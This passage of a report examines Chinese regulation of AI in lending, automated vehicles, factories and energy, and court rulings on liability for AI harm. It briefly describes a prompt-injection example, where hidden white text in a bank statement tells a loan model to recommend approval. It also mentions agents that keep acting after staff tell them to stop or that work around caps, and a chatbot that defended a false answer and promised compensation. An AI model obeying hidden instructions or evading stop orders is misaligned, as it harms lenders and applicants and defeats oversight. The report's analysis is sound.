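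"Running out of control" is much vaguer. It could mean an agent that gets stuck in a loop and keeps sending the same payment, or one that carries on after staff have told it to stop. A cap on daily payments would limit the damage from a loop, but it would be less reliable against an agent that works around its instructions, since that agent might work around the cap too.

All these dangers appear under the heading of network security, next to attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in its input. A loan applicant could, for example, hide an instruction to recommend approval in white text on a white page of a bank statement. Security staff know how to look for such attacks, but they may be less well prepared for an agent that causes harm without an attacker.

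Point 3 probably offers the most practical protection. It directs institutions to limit what an AI system may do and which systems and data it may reach. An agent with no access to the payment system cannot send a payment, whatever has gone wrong with it. A month earlier, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the state planning body and MIIT had issued separate opinions on agents in all sectors (CAC, *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development*, 2026).

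### A refused loan

Suppose a bank wants a generative model to read each personal loan application, along with the applicant's bank statements and credit report, and write a recommendation for a loan officer.

The bank chooses a vendor whose model is on file with the CAC and signs a contract that sets out who is responsible for security. Point 24 bars names, identity numbers, phone numbers and bank card numbers from the training of generative models, so the bank deletes these from 50,000 old loan files before training the model further on them. After testing, the risk management committee approves the application and the bank reports it to the local office of the NFRA. The bank concludes that the model is not explainable enough to decide on its own.

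For example, a delivery driver applies for a loan of 80,000 yuan, and the bank's model recommends refusal because the driver's income is unstable. A loan officer reads the recommendation, agrees and refuses the loan. The officer has made the final decision that point 22 requires. The bank must keep the original data, the model's reasoning path and a record of any thresholds the case triggered, such as a flag for debts above half of income.

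The driver complains. Their income had risen all year except in February, when they went home for the Spring Festival. The bank retrieves the file and finds that the model treated one bad month as a lasting fall in income, and that the officer missed the error. The bank can now correct the decision and look for other seasonal workers with the same problem. This would be much harder without the records, so point 22 is useful here even though the human review failed.

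The driver is in a weaker position than the bank because none of the 32 points gives customers a right to reasons, a second review or access to the records. Point 21 requires institutions to label AI-generated content and tell customers about it. That would cover a refusal letter written by the model, but it does not clearly cover a recommendation that only the officer reads, so the driver may never learn that the bank used a model.

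China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 helps to some extent. People can ask for an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and they can reject one made solely by automated means. But a loan officer made the final decision here, so the bank can argue that it was not solely automated. The human decision that the NFRA requires could therefore weaken the driver's legal protection. If the officer spent only a minute on the file, the driver would lose that protection without getting a careful review.

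The driver can also use the ordinary complaints procedure. Measures that the NFRA's predecessor issued in 2020 give banks 15 days to decide a simple complaint, and longer for a complicated one. The driver should get a reply, but not necessarily a new decision from someone who has not seen the model's recommendation.

It is also unclear how long institutions must keep the evidence. Point 21 requires them to keep logs of a model's development, changes and training for at least as long as the business lasts (业务存续期). For a 20-year mortgage, this plausibly means 20 years. A refused loan has no duration, unless "business" means the bank's whole personal-loan service. Point 22 requires full records of the decision but sets no retention period. A bank that deleted its records of refused applications after a few months would destroy the evidence that the driver needs, and it is hard to tell from the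 text whether this would breach the opinions.

### What a reviewer can catch

A loan officer who cannot explain the model can still catch some of its mistakes, but only those visible in a single loan file.

| Mistake | Can the officer see it in one file? | What else would find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model invents a missed payment | Yes, by checking the credit report | Automatic comparison with the source documents |
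| The model misreads a seasonal fall in income | Often, by reading a full year of statements or phoning the applicant | Tests on seasonal workers |
| The model marks down everyone from one district | No, because each refusal looks reasonable | Comparison of refusals and repayments across districts |
| The model follows a hidden instruction in a document | Rarely | Security tests on uploaded files |

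Some evidence from outside finance suggests that people can correct a model they do not understand. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in the United States where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had other information about the families, so they did not depend on the score alone. A loan officer who sees only the model's summary lacks such information, and needs the original documents and enough time to read them.

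Loan officers also get poor feedback on refusals. Suppose the model recommends refusing 200 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 of the 200 would have repaid. If the officers accept every recommendation, the bank will never see those 60 mistakes, because people who got no loan have nothing to repay. If the officers override the model for 20 of the 200 and five of these borrowers default, their managers will see all five defaults. So agreeing with a refusal is safer for an officer, even when the file gives reason to doubt it. Radiologists get better feedback, since a later scan or biopsy may show them what they missed.

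Human review addresses the NFRA's worry about blame, because the bank can always name the person who decided. But naming someone doesn't improve the decision, and it can be unfair. An officer with three minutes for each file and no access to the original statements has little chance of catching a mistake. The opinions put the primary responsibility on the institution, but under point 3 it must also define the duties of each post. A bank could easily use those duties to blame junior staff for faults in a model that its own risk committee approved.

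The Asian Banker reports that China Construction Bank already combines AI recommendations with expert review in its lending, and presents this as close to what the NFRA wants. That may be right about compliance, but judging whether the review protects customers would require knowing how often the experts disagree with the model and how often they are right when they do.

Banks could find this out fairly easily. They could put a false fact into the model's summary for 100 test files and count how many the officers catch. They could also have officers decide some cases before seeing the recommendation, and compare the results. To estimate how often the model wrongly refuses people, a bank could lend small amounts to a random sample of those it would refuse and see how many repay. The bank would lose money on some of these loans, but few other methods give direct evidence.

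The regular algorithm audits in point 22 and the group assessments in point 23 are more promising than individual review for finding patterns across many files. An auditor with a year of decisions can see that one district has twice the refusal rate of another with the same repayment record, which even a careful loan officer could not notice from one application.

For many loans it may be better to use the language model only to extract income, debts and missed payments from the documents, and to let a simple scorecard produce the recommendation. This might predict defaults slightly less well, but the officer could check each figure against its source, and the bank could tell the driver exactly which figure led to the refusal.

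## Industrial rules: automated vehicles, factories and energy systems

China's vehicle standards contain much more on whether the person is watching, and on what the machine must do if nobody responds, than its medical and financial rules do. This is because a driver on a motorway may have only a few seconds to correct a car, while a radiologist can take a few minutes over a doubtful scan and a loan officer can phone the applicant.

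Most of these requirements are in two mandatory national standards. GB 47955-2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers Level 2 systems, which steer and brake but leave the driver in charge. GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, covers Levels 3 and 4. A Level 3 car drives itself but may signal a person to take over, while a Level 4 car doesn't need anyone to take over within its set conditions.

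Both standards are binding, unlike the NMPA's guidelines or the NFRA's opinions, and Chinese authorities must approve each vehicle model before it goes on sale. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, as the law firm Sidley points out in *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026).

For factories, power stations and mines, the main AI documents are plans for adoption, and the binding duties come mostly from general safety law.

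### Level 2: checking that the driver is watching

In 2026 about 70% of new passenger cars in China had combined driver assistance, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*. The national standard GB 47955-2026 divides these systems into three types: basic single-lane, basic multi-lane and navigation-assisted. Navigation-assisted systems can have the widest range of functions, including turning at junctions and driving round obstacles.

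MIIT's September 2025 draft of the standard sets detailed limits for them. MIIT consulted on a later draft in April 2026, so some figures may have changed before approval.

Under the 2025 draft, the system may switch on only if the driver is belted into the driver's seat, automatic emergency braking is on, and the driver monitoring system and data recorder are working. The car must also check that the driver has completed training and has read and understood the instructions.

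Above 10 km/h, the system has to detect when the driver takes their hands off the wheel and when they look away from the road. It may use head position if the camera briefly can't detect the driver's eyes. If it can't monitor the driver's gaze at all, the car has to stay in its lane.

If a driver keeps ignoring the warnings, a "risk mitigation" function turns on the hazard lights and stops the car, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s², about half as hard as an emergency stop. China Services Info's *draft standards for driver assistance tech a milestone* reports that the driver assistance system then stays off for at least 30 minutes. The same shutoff applies if the driver repeatedly looks away or lets go of the wheel.

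The medical and financial rules contain no equivalent of driver monitoring. A radiologist could accept forty results in a row without looking at the scans, and no rule requires the software to detect this. Driver monitoring at least measures whether the human supervisor is present, though it is imperfect because a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

The draft also keeps the driver in control of the car. The driver must be able to switch the system off with a single action and override its steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. But the system may not let the driver set a standing margin above the speed limit.

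The draft's most exact requirements cover situations with simple physics, such as lane changes. Before changing lanes, the system has to ensure that a car approaching from behind would not need to brake harder than 3 m/s² and would still be at least one second behind after slowing to the same speed. If the sensors detect no car, the system has to assume that one is at the edge of their range, travelling at the speed limit or 120 km/h, whichever is lower, and that it starts braking 0.4 seconds after the manoeuvre begins.

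Suppose a car changes lanes at a steady 80 km/h on a road with a limit of 120 km/h. The car assumed to be approaching from behind gets about 4 metres closer before it brakes, and another 21 metres closer while braking. The one-second gap adds 22 metres, so the sensors must reach at least 47 metres to the rear. If the car changes lanes at 60 km/h, they must reach about 70 metres, because the car behind has to slow down more. A carmaker cannot argue for its own pass threshold here, as the maker of a nodule detector can.

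The track tests provide weaker evidence because, under the draft, testers run each one only once. A car that fails to stop for a particular obstacle one time in ten would pass that test 90% of the time. The testers also drive the car on public roads and review the maker's documents, and Gasgoo reports that the final standard keeps both checks.

Some clauses in the draft state what the system's design must achieve, while others state only what its aim (目标) must be, such as following traffic rules. If outside factors cause the car to miss one of these aims in a road test, the testers use the maker's documents to decide whether it complies.

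### Levels 3 and 4: the safety case

GB 44721-2026 requires an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. The system must also not create unreasonable risks for its users or other people on the road, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026).

This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is also very hard to prove by driving that a system meets this standard. If attentive drivers had one fatal crash every 100 million km, a maker's system would have to drive about 300 million km without a fatal crash for the maker to be 95% confident that it was no worse. A major software update could make much of that evidence out of date.

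Makers have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The draft that MIIT published for approval in June 2026 required a chain of claims, arguments and evidence, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

For example, a maker might claim that its car will stop for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked bus on a 40 km/h street. It could argue that the car reacts within 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s², so it stops in about 11 metres. The evidence would be thousands of simulated runs, some track tests with a dummy, and records from road tests. The car would still hit a pedestrian who appears 8 metres ahead, so the maker has to justify that risk or make the car slow down near parked buses.

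The appendix on the safety case was the longest part of the spring 2026 draft that Sidley analysed. Makers would have to describe the system's functions and architecture, identify hazards and explain how they tested for them. They would grade hazard scenarios by Automotive Safety Integrity Level, a scale that combines how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily people could control it.

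The maker also needs a safety-management system that covers design, production and cars already on the road. This requirement builds on the 2023 pilot guide from MIIT and three other ministries, which required carmakers to have a single department in charge of developing automated vehicles, with dedicated teams for functional safety, cybersecurity and software updates.

Assessors examine this management system and the safety case. Outside testers then check the car in simulation, on a track and on public roads. Internet Info Agency lists three recommended standards for these tests, which shows how a mandatory standard can give recommended ones practical force. Under the June draft, the simulation results also had to be consistent with those from real vehicles, because a simulator that overstates the grip of wet roads will produce misleadingly good results however many tests it runs.

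Sidley's main criticism is that words such as "reasonable", "appropriate" and "sufficient" leave the approving authorities a lot of discretion. Its analysis is based on an AI-generated translation, so it is probably more reliable on the draft's structure than on fine distinctions in wording. Still, the criticism applies well to the human benchmark, because two assessors could read the same safety case and disagree about whether an attentive driver would have avoided a crash.

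Sidley also found that the draft was much more detailed on Level 3 than on Level 4, even though a Level 4 car may have nobody at the wheel. For example, it tied a Level 3 car's top speed to how far ahead the car can detect obstacles and how well it can brake. A car that reliably detects obstacles 100 metres ahead, reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² could safely travel at about 105 km/h. Regulators can write such limits much more easily for motorways, where traffic is fairly predictable, than for a robotaxi in a crowded street market.

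New models must comply from July 2027. Models approved earlier would have another 13 months under the June draft, according to SESEC's *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards* (2026).

### A driver who does not take over

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway and detects roadworks it is not designed to handle. It signals the driver to take over, but the driver has passed out.

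The car should monitor whether the driver is fit to take over. If the driver does not take over, the car has to carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre on its own. In the draft that EVMagz describes, this could mean changing lanes and stopping where the car doesn't obstruct traffic, with the hazard lights on. The warnings would continue until the car was in a safe state.

UN Regulation No. 157, on which MIIT's drafters relied heavily for Level 3, gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond and normally limits braking in the manoeuvre to 4 m/s². The Chinese limits may differ, but with the UN figures the sequence would be roughly as follows.

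| Time after the request | What the car does | What the recorder should store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 seconds | Asks the driver to take over | Time of the request |
| By 4 seconds | Makes the warning stronger | No separate entry needed |
| 10 seconds | Starts the minimum-risk manoeuvre | Time the manoeuvre began |
| About 17 seconds | Comes to a stop, if it brakes in its own lane | Data on the crash, if there is one |

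The car travels about 280 metres while it waits for the driver to take over and another 95 while braking. It therefore needs information about the roadworks some 375 metres in advance, probably from a map or a traffic service, since its cameras may not detect them from that far away. A tyre lying 80 metres ahead is too close for a takeover request to help, so the car has to avoid it without the driver, or at least brake.

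China's draft safety standard requires the car to reach a safe state when the driver fails as a backup. This limits how far carmakers can rely on the driver to handle anything the system can't, which they may be tempted to do. *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026) notes that the requirement brings Level 3 closer to Level 4.

A conscious driver can cause a different problem by grabbing the wheel in a panic. According to Sidley, the spring draft required a Level 3 car to check that the driver could take over and respond appropriately before allowing them to intervene. If the translation is right, a Level 3 car may briefly withhold control, whereas the Level 2 draft required the system to respond to the driver at any moment. Both rules make sense for their own level, but a driver who switches between the two kinds of car could easily confuse them.

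A separate standard, GB 44497-2024, has required the recorder since January 2026. MIIT's Level 2 draft defines two kinds of record, which also help to explain the table. For a simple event, the recorder stores a time stamp and the data from that moment. For a more serious one, it stores data from a period before and after the event, and can lock the data so that later journeys don't overwrite it.

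An investigator could learn from such a record that the driver had ten seconds to act and did nothing. The investigator would also need driver-monitoring data to find out whether the driver was asleep, ill or watching a film.

### Remote help for Level 4

A Level 4 car must operate without help from anyone inside it, so makers often have control-centre staff who can assist. Sidley reports that the spring draft allowed remote help after collisions and malfunctions, or when a passenger asked for it, but limited how far remote staff could take part in the driving. The June draft required the car to manage risks without relying on remote staff to drive.

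A remote worker can either advise an automated car or steer it. A worker who is advising might confirm that the car can pass a lorry parked across its lane, and the car would then choose its own path and speed. If the worker were steering the car at 50 km/h, a one-second delay in the connection would let it travel 14 metres before it responded, and a lost connection would leave the worker unable to steer it at all.

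Cities have their own rules for tests and demonstrations. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide compiled with language models, summarises the measures that Shanghai adopted in October 2026. Each vehicle needs its own remote safety officer by default, but with approval one officer may cover up to three. If a driverless vehicle gets stuck, the operator must send someone to it within 15 minutes.

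These ratios are adequate if cars need help at different times. But a sudden flood could stop all three of an officer's cars at once, leaving two waiting. It is therefore important that a Level 4 car can reach a safe place without remote help.

### The draft traffic law

The two standards regulate the car but don't settle who is penalized when it runs a red light. The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would settle that nationwide, but it is not yet in force. It had its first reading on 25 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 26 September, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026).

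Its chapter on automated vehicles, Articles 95 to 103, first defines them as cars that carry out the whole driving task in place of the driver, within set conditions. A car with only driver assistance counts as an ordinary car, as does an automated car whose automated function is off. The driver of a Level 2 car therefore remains responsible. The Supreme People's Court has also applied this principle to assisted driving, in Guiding Case 271.

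Article 96 would require a new model to pass a test of whether it follows traffic rules before the authorities allowed its production or import. The maker would also have to prevent the automated function from switching on outside its design conditions. This is a stronger safeguard than a warning in the manual, which the NMPA often accepts when a nodule detector performs badly on certain patients. Owners could not modify the function, and Article 157 would allow a fine of up to ten times the illegal gains for modifying it.

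If a car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, Article 97 would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible. A company that believes the violation was unrelated to the automated function would have to prove it. This is sensible because the company has the software and most of the data, while the owner may not know why the car broke the rule.

Police could obtain the car's data after a crash, and the maker would have to cooperate with the investigation (Article 98). Automated cars would also need compulsory insurance (Article 99). Article 101 would probably have the largest effect on safety. Under it, the Ministry of Public Security and other departments would assess the risks of automated driving functions, and the authorities could order a dangerous system suspended or banned. A software fault can affect every car of a model at once, so dealing with it one driver at a time makes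 little sense.

Makers would have to train owners, supply clear manuals and videos, and avoid advertising that overstates what the car can do (Article 102). The police ministry would still have to write the detailed rules on tests and violations (Article 103).

The draft has a serious gap at the moment of handover. Suppose the driver in the motorway example wakes up after nine seconds, grabs the wheel and swerves across a solid line one second later. The automated function is now off, so on a literal reading the driver has committed the violation, despite having had only one second to assess the road.

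Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on the chapter, told Sixth Tone that liability during handover remains unresolved (*China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law*). Zheng also warned that carmakers could deactivate a system or tamper with it after an accident to avoid liability, and called for clearer rules on how long they must store data.

The recorder helps with this only if investigators can trust it. Article 97 requires the maker to prove that a violation was unrelated to the automated function, but it is less clear who must prove that the function was on. If the owner says it was on and the maker's data show it was off, the police will need an independent way to check the data. A copy that the maker cannot alter would help, as would a visible signal. In October 2026, MIIT proposed blue-green lamps for vehicles with automated driving, with requirements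 linked to whether the system is active.

Article 97 covers traffic violations, so it does not decide who compensates an injured pedestrian. The Civil Code, the Supreme People's Court's September 2026 opinions and other articles of the draft deal with compensation.

### Six drafts on vehicle AI

Safety cases are easier to write for software with separate parts. In a traditional driving system, one program recognises objects, another predicts where they will go and a third plans the car's path. If the car brakes for no reason, an engineer can often find which program went wrong. For example, the first program may have labelled a shadow as a child.

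Many newer systems are end-to-end models, in which one neural network learns to turn camera images into a path or steering commands. Such a model may drive more smoothly because no programmer had to define every situation in advance. But it may never label the shadow, so the engineers would have to look for the cause of the braking by altering the images and seeing when it stops. A bank can test a language model's explanation in a similar way, by changing the loan file.

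On 10 November 2026 the vehicle standards committee published six drafts on AI in cars, open for comment until 10 December. One covers developing end-to-end models, and another covers testing driving systems that use them. A third sets out technical requirements and tests for AI driving systems more generally. The others cover information security, data security, and AI risk assessment and governance. All six would be guiding technical documents (GB/Z), which carmakers are not legally required to follow.

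They could still influence safety cases, because assessors need something to compare a maker's evidence with when deciding whether it is "sufficient". The draft on end-to-end testing is probably the most urgently needed. If a maker retrains an end-to-end model on 10,000 examples of cyclists, the model may get better with cyclists and worse with motorcycles. Nobody can tell this from the code, so the maker has to repeat a large set of old tests after every update.

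The NMPA's distinction between major and minor updates could be a useful model here, but a single overall score would not be enough because a car has far more functions than a nodule detector. A carmaker could instead compare results for each kind of road user, road and weather, and treat a significant fall in any of them as a major change.

The government already has part of the procedure. GB 44496-2024 requires carmakers to manage software updates, and the June draft of GB 44721-2026 included the driving software in the approval of each vehicle model. It will be harder for the approving authority to decide which retrained versions still count as the software it approved.

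### Factories

MIIT's 2026 opinions on manufacturing are mainly about getting factories to use AI. By 2027, MIIT and its partners want three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing, along with 1,000 advanced industrial agents and 500 typical applications. The targets are numbers of systems, so a province could meet its share without measuring how often an agent gives a wrong command.

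The binding duties come from the Work Safety Law, which the NPC Standing Committee amended in 2021. The law applies to factories whether or not they use AI, and it gives the business that runs the factory primary responsibility for safety. Within the business, the person in overall charge bears first responsibility.

Suppose a chemical plant buys an AI controller that adjusts a reactor's temperature to save energy. Under the law, a business that adopts new technology must understand its safety characteristics, take effective protective measures and train workers to use it.

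"Understand" is a hard standard to meet for a neural network. The plant's engineers can observe how the controller behaves in normal production, but they may not know what it would do if a temperature sensor failed. They could test it on a simulator with false readings. They could also have it make recommendations for several months, while operators set the temperature, before allowing it to control the reactor. The law does not specifically require either step.

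The best protection is probably a much simpler device that cuts off the heating at, say, 180°C, whatever the controller does. Engineers can test this device without understanding the AI, and it doesn't depend on an operator who may be watching twenty other screens. The law also forbids businesses from switching off alarms and protective equipment that directly affect safety, or falsifying their data. So a manager is not allowed to disable the cut-off, even if it keeps interrupting an otherwise efficient controller.

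Workers have the right to stop work or leave when they are in immediate danger. This protects them, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can still run the plant by hand. Banks have the same problem with credit officers, but a bank can at least stop lending for a day, whereas a chemical reaction may continue after the controller has stopped.

### Energy and mines

In September 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission and the National Energy Administration issued opinions on AI in energy that also focus on adoption. By 2027 they want at least five specialised large models in deep use in industries such as power grids, electricity generation, coal, and oil and gas. They also plan at least ten demonstration projects and a hundred typical applications. The plan includes nuclear power, where a mistake could do far more harm than in most factories.

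The term "AI in energy" covers very different risks. If a model badly overestimates tomorrow's wind power, the grid operator can usually make up the shortfall with reserve power. A model that switches power lines on and off could cause a blackout within seconds. Operators could reasonably use the forecasting model after comparing it with the old method for a few months, but the switching model would need much stronger evidence, including tests on rare faults.

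Requiring a person to approve each action would not always help. Protective relays already disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, much faster than a dispatcher could read a warning. When an action must be that fast, it is better to limit in advance what the AI may do. For example, the operator could let it choose only among switching plans that a conventional program has already checked for overloads.

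The binding rules that limit AI in this way are mostly about cyberattacks. Departmental rules on power-control systems, in force since January 2025, require power companies to separate the networks that control equipment from those they use for management. An AI assistant on the office network should therefore have no direct route to a circuit breaker. The rules protect against hackers and some of an AI system's mistakes, but they do little about a faulty model that the company itself has installed in the control network.

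Mine regulators promote automation mainly as a safety measure. In April 2024 the National Mine Safety Administration and six other bodies set targets for 2026. Intelligent coal mines should account for at least 60% of China's coal capacity, and machines should replace people in at least 30% of dangerous or heavy jobs in coal mines. The number of people working underground should fall by at least 10%.

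This is a good reason to automate, since a roof collapse can't kill a worker who is on the surface. But moving workers to the surface also changes what human takeover means, because the operator of a remote-controlled coal cutter sees the coal face only through cameras and sensors, and dust or a broken cable can cut off both. The machine then has to stop safely by itself, much like a robotaxi that has lost contact with its control centre. The ventilation and pumps, however, have to keep running, because stopping them could let gas build up or flood the mine.

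## Court rulings on who answers for harm

When an AI system causes harm in China, who pays depends largely on whether the courts treat it as a product or a service. A carmaker has to compensate people injured by a defective car even if it took all reasonable care. The provider of a chatbot normally pays only if the injured person proves it was careless.

The regulators' rules don't settle these disputes. A bank customer who wants money has to sue, usually under the Civil Code.

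### The Civil Code's three rules

In an analysis of recent court guidance, Zhao sets out the Code's three rules on fault, which differ mainly in who has to prove what.

| Rule | When it applies | What the injured person must prove | How the defendant can avoid paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fault | Whenever no law sets a different rule | The harm, its cause and the defendant's fault | Cast enough doubt on any of these |
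| Presumed fault | Only where a law provides for it, as for misuse of personal data | The harm and its cause | Prove that it was not at fault |
| No fault | Only where a law provides for it, as for defective products | The harm and its cause, and for products normally the defect too | Prove a defence in the law, such as that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale |

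The delivery driver whose bank refused a loan of 80,000 yuan could argue that the bank mishandled personal data if the bank's model had falsely reported a missed payment. If the court treated the case as a personal data claim, the bank would have to prove that it had taken proper care. The driver would still have to show a loss, such as 4,800 yuan a year in extra interest charged by a more expensive lender.

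Even under no-fault liability, a passenger hurt in a self-driving car must show that something was wrong with the car, though not that the maker was careless. When a neural network is involved, proving a defect can be almost as hard as proving carelessness.

### The Supreme People's Court's opinions

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院) issued *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), which gives lower courts 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes. Under Article 3, liability normally requires proof of fault. Judges may presume fault, or impose liability without fault, only where a law clearly provides for it.

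The court could have issued a formal judicial interpretation, which has more legal force than opinions. Such interpretations are slow to draft because the court means them to last, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People's Congress & the Supreme People's Court* (2026). When drafting the opinions, the court consulted local courts, government bodies, industry and scholars, but not the general public. Companies that build AI may therefore have had more influence on the opinions than people harmed by AI.

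Judges deciding whether someone was at fault should consider how people use the system, how autonomous and transparent it is, and how much harm it could do. For developers and providers, they also look at what precautions the company took and what was technically possible. For users, they look at how well the person could foresee and control the harm.

Article 3 does not explain whether each factor increases or reduces liability. If an AI agent makes most of its own choices, its user has less control and may be less to blame, but letting such an agent run without supervision could be careless. If the system is opaque, a judge could also blame the developer for selling something nobody understands, or excuse the developer because it could not have foreseen the mistake.

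The opinions leave responsibility with the people and companies that develop, provide or use AI. Zhao reads them as not treating AI itself as a responsible legal actor.

The main exception to the fault rule is for physical products. The law professor Sun Haoliang (2026) explains in *规则转译* that products such as self-driving cars come under product liability because they act directly on people and property. To decide whether such a product is defective, judges should consider its nature and purpose, its ability to learn on its own and how much the user controls it.

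### Guiding Case 271: asleep in the passenger seat

In September 2025 a man surnamed Wang, who had been drinking, set off in a car with its driver-assistance system on. He used an illegal accessory that stops such a system from detecting an inattentive driver, then lay down in the front passenger seat and slept. The car travelled on public roads for 20 minutes before it stopped, according to Yicai's *读懂最高法新规* (2026).

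The court had to decide whether Wang was driving, and it found that he was. An assistance system cannot take the driver's place, so the person who activates it is still driving and must keep the car safe. The *People's Daily* reporter Wei Zhezhe (2026) explains in *辅助驾驶,车主不能免责!* that someone who uses an accessory to evade the monitoring remains the driver even outside the driver's seat. The court convicted Wang of dangerous driving, sentenced him to a month and 15 days of detention, and fined him 4,000 yuan.

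The Supreme People's Court published the case as Guiding Case 271 on 13 February 2026, so lower courts must refer to it in similar cases. Its September opinions add that a person who uses such an accessory and causes an accident can face criminal charges.

The decision is easy to defend on its facts because Wang deliberately defeated a safeguard designed to keep him awake and watching. It is harsher on a sober driver who looks away because the carmaker advertised the system as "self-driving". That driver is still responsible for the car, but under the opinions, consumers harmed by false or misleading claims about a car's level of automation can seek compensation from the maker or seller.

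### When the driver and the car are both at fault

Guiding Case 271 concerns punishment, while Article 11 of the opinions covers how compensation can be divided between the driver and the carmaker. Until a special law exists, judges apply the ordinary rules on traffic accidents and defective products to assisted and automated cars. According to the court's official commentary, as reported by Yicai, judges first decide each party's share of responsibility for the accident, then look at the cause of the crash to decide who ultimately pays.

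If a Level 2 car with a defective braking system fails to brake for a cyclist while its driver is looking at a phone, the cyclist can sue the driver and the maker together. Under Article 1172 of the Civil Code, each pays according to its share of responsibility, or half if the court cannot determine the shares. If the cyclist's losses were 1 million yuan and the maker was 30% responsible, the maker would pay 300,000 yuan.

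The commentary argues that suing both the driver and the maker helps victims when the driver has no money and too little insurance. It helps only up to the maker's share. If the driver in this example can pay nothing, the cyclist has to rely on insurance for the other 700,000 yuan.

Drivers have long complained about systems that switch off a second before a crash and leave them with the blame. At 100 km/h a car travels 28 metres in that second, so the driver has almost no chance to react. But a late switch-off is not automatically a defect, and somebody still has to show that the system was unreasonably dangerous. *National Business Daily*'s *"临危甩锅"成历史！* (2026) is therefore too optimistic in suggesting that Article 11 may end this practice.

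Two earlier disputes over automatic emergency braking suggest that the outcome can depend on the warnings in the car's manual. Dai, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, describe one in which the court found an electric car defective. In the other, the Taizhou Intermediate People's Court accepted that the braking system could not detect certain targets in some situations. Because the manual clearly warned of this, the court ruled that the danger was not unreasonable and the car was not defective.

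This reasoning is fair to a buyer who could have read the warning, but much less fair to a cyclist who never saw the manual. It also gives carmakers a reason to list every weakness in the manual instead of fixing the ones they can.

Article 11 contains no rule for dividing liability between the maker and the occupants of a self-driving car. Zhang Li, dean of the law school at China University of Political Science and Law, told Yicai that this is probably because such a car has no driver. Zhang thought occupants might still have some duty to supervise the car, but that courts have heard too few cases involving these cars to say.

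### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

The best-known Chinese ruling on a chatbot's mistakes comes from the Hangzhou Internet Court, which hears online disputes. A user asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and its answer described a campus that does not exist. When the user objected, the chatbot generated a reply defending the answer and promising 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. After the user gave it the university's own information, it generated a reply acknowledging the mistake.

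The user sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. The developer argued that the promise was not legally its own, that it had taken proper care and that the user had proved no real loss, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*. The court agreed on all three points.

The court reasoned that the promise was not a binding offer because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make one, either for itself or as the developer's agent. It also reasoned that the developer had not used the chatbot to announce an offer of its own, and that an ordinary user could not reasonably rely on a sentence the model had generated at random.

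Sixth Tone reported that the court then classified the chatbot as a service and applied ordinary fault rules rather than product liability, so the user had to prove fault and actual harm. The law firm Gowling WLG concludes that errors alone do not make a provider liable, because liability depends on the provider's conduct.

The court said that providers have a strict duty to keep out content that the law forbids, must warn users clearly that answers may be wrong, and should use the industry's usual methods to make answers more reliable. This developer had displayed warnings and had its model look up documents before answering. The false answer about a campus had also not affected the user's application, so there was no loss to compensate. The court dismissed the claim, apparently in December 2025, and the press reported the ruling in January.

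The ruling does not bind other courts, although Sixth Tone calls it a precedent. The law firm Covington (2026) makes the same point about Chinese judgments in general. The Supreme People's Court adopted the same fault rule in September, which probably matters more than this ruling.

*People's Court Daily*'s *技术不是"免责牌"* (2026) contrasts the Hangzhou case, which the provider won, with one in which a provider was held liable because its model generated a fabricated criminal charge. Article 7 of the opinions requires a provider to act promptly once someone sends evidence that its model is generating content that damages their reputation or privacy. If the violation is obvious, the provider may be liable even without a notice.

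These rules suit false statements that a provider can block after a complaint. They do little for a patient told by a chatbot to take ten times the normal dose of a heart drug, because a notice sent afterwards comes too late. If the court treats the chatbot as a service, the patient must prove the developer was careless.

### A missed lung nodule

The opinions have no article on medicine, and none of the AI cases that the court's commentators cite involves a diagnosis. There seems to be no leading ruling on a wrong AI-assisted diagnosis, so the likely result has to be inferred from general rules.

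Suppose the approved nodule detector misses a 6 mm nodule, the doctor signs a normal report, and a year later the patient has advanced lung cancer. The patient could sue the hospital, the software maker or both.

The hospital is liable if its staff fell below the standard of care at the time. The Civil Code presumes fault in a few situations, such as when the hospital hid or altered the medical records. Otherwise the patient has to prove fault, and a 2017 Supreme People's Court interpretation lets the patient ask the court to order an expert assessment. If a competent radiologist would have seen the nodule by reading the whole scan, the missing mark is a weak defense.

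A village doctor might have a better defence, because the same interpretation allows judges to consider local medical standards and the qualifications of the clinic and its staff. A doctor who rarely reads CT scans may therefore not be at fault for missing a small nodule, even though national policy relies on such doctors to check the software.

The patient's other option is to claim that the detector was defective. Under Article 1223 of the Code, a patient harmed by a defective medical device can seek compensation from either the maker or the hospital, and a hospital that pays can recover the money from the maker. Under the 2017 interpretation, the patient has to show only that the hospital used the device and that the device caused the harm, and the defendants must then prove that it was not defective. These rules should cover software that the NMPA has registered as a device, although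 Sun's account of product liability is about products with a physical form.

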